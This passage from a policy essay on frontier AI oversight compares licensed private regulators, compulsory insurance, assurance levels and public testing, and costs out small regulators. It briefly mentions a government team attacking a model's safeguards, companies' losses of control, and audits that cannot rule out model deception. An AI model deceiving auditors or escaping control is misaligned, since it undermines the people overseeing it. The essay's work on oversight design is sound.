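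**Liability and information.** Companies may record less about their failures if the records could help someone sue them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that cyber insurers may avoid collecting details of incidents because their customers' opponents in court could obtain them. AI developers have a similar worry now that California is using OpenAI's own count of its losses of control against the company. A law could reduce this conflict by lowering fines for companies that report incidents promptly and reserving the heaviest fines for those that hide them. It shouldn't excuse the conduct that caused the incident, or a careless company could escape punishment by reporting itself.

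A large developer may soon face an Illinois auditor, a Californian IVO, evaluators working for the EU AI Office and an insurer's assessor, all of whom want the same records. Repeating a test is useful if the second team works independently and could reach a different result. Having four teams interview the same manager about the same policy is much less useful. Regulators could have the developer keep one file of raw results for all the assessors, who would each reach their own conclusions.

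### Who sets the standard, pays the checker and checks the checker

The main proposals for organizing this work differ most in who controls the checker:

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators, including most IVO schemes | The government sets outcomes, and the private body works out the technical requirements | The company | The government, which can withdraw the licence |
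| Compulsory liability insurance | Courts decide what a company is liable for, and insurers set conditions for cover | The company chooses and pays the insurer, which arranges its own checks | The insurer loses money if its checks are poor |
| Audits to rising assurance levels | An outside body defines how deep each level goes | Usually the company | A proposed "auditor of auditors" |
| Direct public testing | The government | The government, through taxes or a levy | Legislators, courts and outsiders who read the published results |

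#### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the results they want, license several private regulators, and require each company to buy oversight from one it chooses. (Clark works at Anthropic.) The private regulators would develop their own tests and monitoring tools, and companies could switch regulators.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would report to federal officials. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under IVO schemes such as this one, developers would usually select and pay the organizations that certify them.

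Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because each would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. This is convincing where the government can measure the outcome. If the cars overseen by one private regulator crash more often than other cars, officials can see it in the accident statistics.

The case for judging testing firms by outcomes is less convincing for catastrophic risk. Hadfield and Clark sketch a scheme to stop people using AI to make biological weapons, in which a group of experts decides whether a testing firm's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is safe. The experts can't wait for an attack to find out whether the firm was right, so they would need to test some models themselves or have someone do it for them.

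The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Under the scheme, a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but this is less of an advantage when there are only a few companies to oversee. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among private regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. They also warn that the model fails if governments don't oversee the private regulators properly. Their examples include the agencies that rated financial products before the 2008 crisis, which were shielded from liability for their errors.

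A government could still license evaluators but assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund, instead of letting each company choose its own. According to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic itself has suggested pooled funding as one way to keep evaluators financially independent of any single developer.

A market of private regulators has a clearer advantage for companies that operate in many countries. Several governments could license the same private regulator, each under its own requirements, so a company wouldn't need a separate audit for every country. But if the governments all relied on one firm, they would share its mistakes.

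#### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. An auditor that made the same mistake would still collect its fee. If a law required $1 billion of cover, an insurer that put the chance of a full claim at 1% a year would expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year. If the company had misled it and the true chance were 3%, the average would be $30 million.

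Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would examine the companies they cover closely enough. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks, hoping that insurers would reward companies for better security. Instead, insurers sent out long questionnaires and mostly set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A company could truthfully answer that it used an extra login check even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A surge of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, because data on past harm is scarce and models are difficult to assess. They recommend that governments require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers.

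A blog post published by the Institute for Law and AI, written by someone who works for the AI insurer AIUC, replies with the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, which the owner has little reason to pay for. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection, so it may pay for the work. By the same reasoning, one insurer covering all the frontier developers could gain from paying for safety research that no single developer would fund. It would have no competitor to undercut its prices, although it could become complacent.

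Insurance seems more likely to work after audits than instead of them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, says the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see whether the safeguards a customer claims exist. It notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature without solving this problem. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that the independent checks in the FRONTIER Act would make AI insurance possible. Insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group on frontier AI. If a certificate protected a company from lawsuits, its insurer would therefore have much less to lose and less reason to check the company's safeguards.

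Private insurers can't cover the largest catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything they own. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for developers above a threshold of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, which Trout recommends basing on the model's effective compute. Compute reports would then provide the figures needed to calculate the fee. But if the fee depended only on effective compute, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount. Cyber insurers made a similar mistake when they based premiums on revenue.

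#### Rising assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how deeply an auditor has looked, so a government could require a basic audit first and a deeper one later. Even the best audits available can't rule out serious deception, and the public may read a certificate as proof of safety. If the certificate states the assurance level, readers can at least see how far the auditor relied on the company, which they couldn't tell from the word "audited" alone.

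Setting a date for a higher level could persuade companies to prepare for it, for instance by giving auditors more access, but it can't guarantee that the necessary methods will exist by then. A law should therefore let officials postpone the date, but require them to explain publicly what is missing.

#### Direct public testing

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments would be bad at inventing the technology needed to oversee AI even if they could hire top engineers, because public employees lack the incentives and support to take the risks involved. Guha and colleagues likewise wrote that no US agency was well placed to audit AI.

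UK AISI's ten-hour attack on the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards shows that public employees can do this work well. Hadfield and Clark's argument is stronger for software that monitors millions of transactions at a company, since private firms are used to building and maintaining such products. Governments could buy that software and still employ their own testers to decide what to test and whether to believe the results.

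A frontier AI regulator has good reasons to combine public testing with private audits, but not to let developers choose their own auditors. There are too few developers to support a healthy market for audits, and too few past disasters for an insurer or a licensing agency to judge auditors by their results.

### A regulator with thirty staff

A hypothetical regulator with 30 staff, each working 44 weeks a year, has 1,320 staff-weeks to divide among its tasks. If management, legal work, training and writing standards take up half of these, 660 are left for testing and investigations.

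Five companies make 20 major releases a year between them. A full evaluation of one release takes six people eight weeks, or 48 staff-weeks. Evaluating all 20 would take 960 staff-weeks, which is more than the regulator can supply.

Private auditors could instead evaluate all 20, while the regulator fully re-tests a random six. The re-tests take 288 staff-weeks and leave 372. If investigating an incident takes 20 staff-weeks, the regulator can use 200 of those to investigate ten incidents. It can then check the other 14 audits by repeating a random quarter of the tests in each, which takes 12 staff-weeks per audit, or 168 in total. Every auditor then knows that the regulator will repeat at least some of its work.

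If the regulator had only ten staff, it would have 220 staff-weeks for all this work, too few for six full re-tests. Four would take 192, leaving time for one incident. It would do better to drop full re-tests and back-check ten of the 20 audits, chosen at random, which would take 120 staff-weeks and leave time for five incidents.

| | 30 staff | 10 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-weeks for testing and investigations | 660 | 220 |
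| Full re-tests | 6 | 0 |
| Back-checks of a quarter of the tests | 14 | 10 |
| Incident investigations | 10 | 5 |
| Audits that nobody checks | 0 | 10 |
| Chance that officials repeat any particular test | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Smallest fine that deters a false result worth $50 million | About $210 million | $800 million |

The larger regulator has a 30% chance of repeating all of a release's tests and a 70% chance of repeating a quarter of them, so on average it repeats 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 47.5%, of the tests. The smaller regulator repeats a quarter of the tests for half the releases, or 12.5% on average. The fines follow from the honesty condition, assuming that repeating a test exposes a false result half the time.

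A regulator with a third of the staff is only about a quarter as likely to repeat a given test, so it needs a fine nearly four times as large. An EU fine could reach $800 million for a company with annual turnover of about $27 billion or more. Fines in New York and Illinois, which are at most $3 million per violation, would be far too small for either regulator.

The smaller regulator also has problems that the table doesn't show. Partial back-checks can reveal that an auditor reported a false result, but are unlikely to reveal a danger that the auditor never tested for. A full evaluation gives officials a better chance of finding one. A major incident that occupied six people for half the year would use 132 staff-weeks, which is a fifth of the larger regulator's testing time but 60% of the smaller one's. The smaller regulator would then have to cancel some back-checks in the year when trust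 in the companies was lowest. Its testers, the equivalent of only five full-time staff, are also unlikely to include experts in cyberattacks, biology and the inner workings of models.

In the example, the private auditors and the larger regulator together spend 1,416 staff-weeks on evaluations, re-tests and back-checks, compared with 960 if the regulator evaluated everything itself. With 53 staff, the regulator could evaluate all 20 releases and investigate ten incidents without private auditors. Private audits make sense if the government can't hire the 23 more skilled people this would take, if it wants a second opinion, or if releases could increase faster than the regulator's staff. They also make sense for checking company procedures, which the example leaves out.

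### What to build first

California legislators tried several times to require AI audits before they had decided who could perform them. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly audit, and an earlier version of a 2025 law on companion chatbots required regular ones, but both laws passed without these requirements. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes business groups that described the auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", with no standards for audits or auditors. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, to what standard, and how to keep auditors independent, competent and accountable.

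The business groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but they had a point. An audit duty achieves little if officials can't see the full report, judge its quality or act on it. A sensible order of construction would be:

1. Give officials the right to see a company's raw results and full audit reports and to test its models. Make companies keep the evidence, including the version of the model they tested.
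2. Hire a small technical team that can use these rights.
3. Write a minimum standard for audits that doesn't depend on what each company has promised. It might specify how many attempts a tester makes and require the auditor to report every failed test.
4. Register auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, and start back-checking their work. The regulator needs the power to remove a bad auditor.
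5. Make audits compulsory, beginning with claims that auditors already know how to check.
6. Consider compulsory insurance, or giving certificates some weight in court, once back-checks have shown that the audits are reliable.

A government that waits for perfect standards may never reach the fifth step, and audit firms have little reason to hire people until they have customers. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government announce when licensing will begin and when companies must have a contract with a licensed firm. These deadlines would give firms time to prepare and the government time to build its own team.

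Illinois could partly make up for its lack of oversight of auditors by accepting only firms on California's register, which is due to be ready a month before the Illinois audit duty begins. The legislature would probably have to amend the Act to require this, and Illinois would still need the right to read the full reports.

A government with little money should start with incident reports and whistleblower protection. Both help a small team find serious problems without searching every company. Guha and colleagues also recommend first gathering information about emerging risks, for example by requiring reports of harmful events. They suggest finding ways to oversee private audits and advise against creating a large new AI agency.

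The history of cybersecurity is a reason not to delay. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report leaks of personal data. Schwarcz and Wolff note that Congress didn't pass a law requiring reports of cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, after years of hoping that insurers would collect the data.

Five technical staff would cost about $1.25 million a year, at $250,000 each including overheads. A levy of $250,000 on each of five developers could cover this. If the team spent half its time on testing and investigations, it would have 110 staff-weeks for them, enough to investigate three incidents and back-check a quarter of the tests in four audits. The team could begin with evaluations that companies commission voluntarily, if it had the legal right to see them.

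The government also has to decide where these people should work. Guha and colleagues discuss a central office of AI experts that other agencies could consult. Agencies might ignore the office if consultation were voluntary, but requiring it could cause delays and resentment. New York City's consumer department could have consulted the city's technology office about hiring audits but didn't. A small government would probably do better to put its experts in the office that brings cases against AI companies and lend them to other agencies.

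The team can postpone buying a large computing cluster, and hire contractors when an incident requires a specialist. After a year or two of investigating incidents, it should have a much better idea of what a compulsory audit ought to cover.
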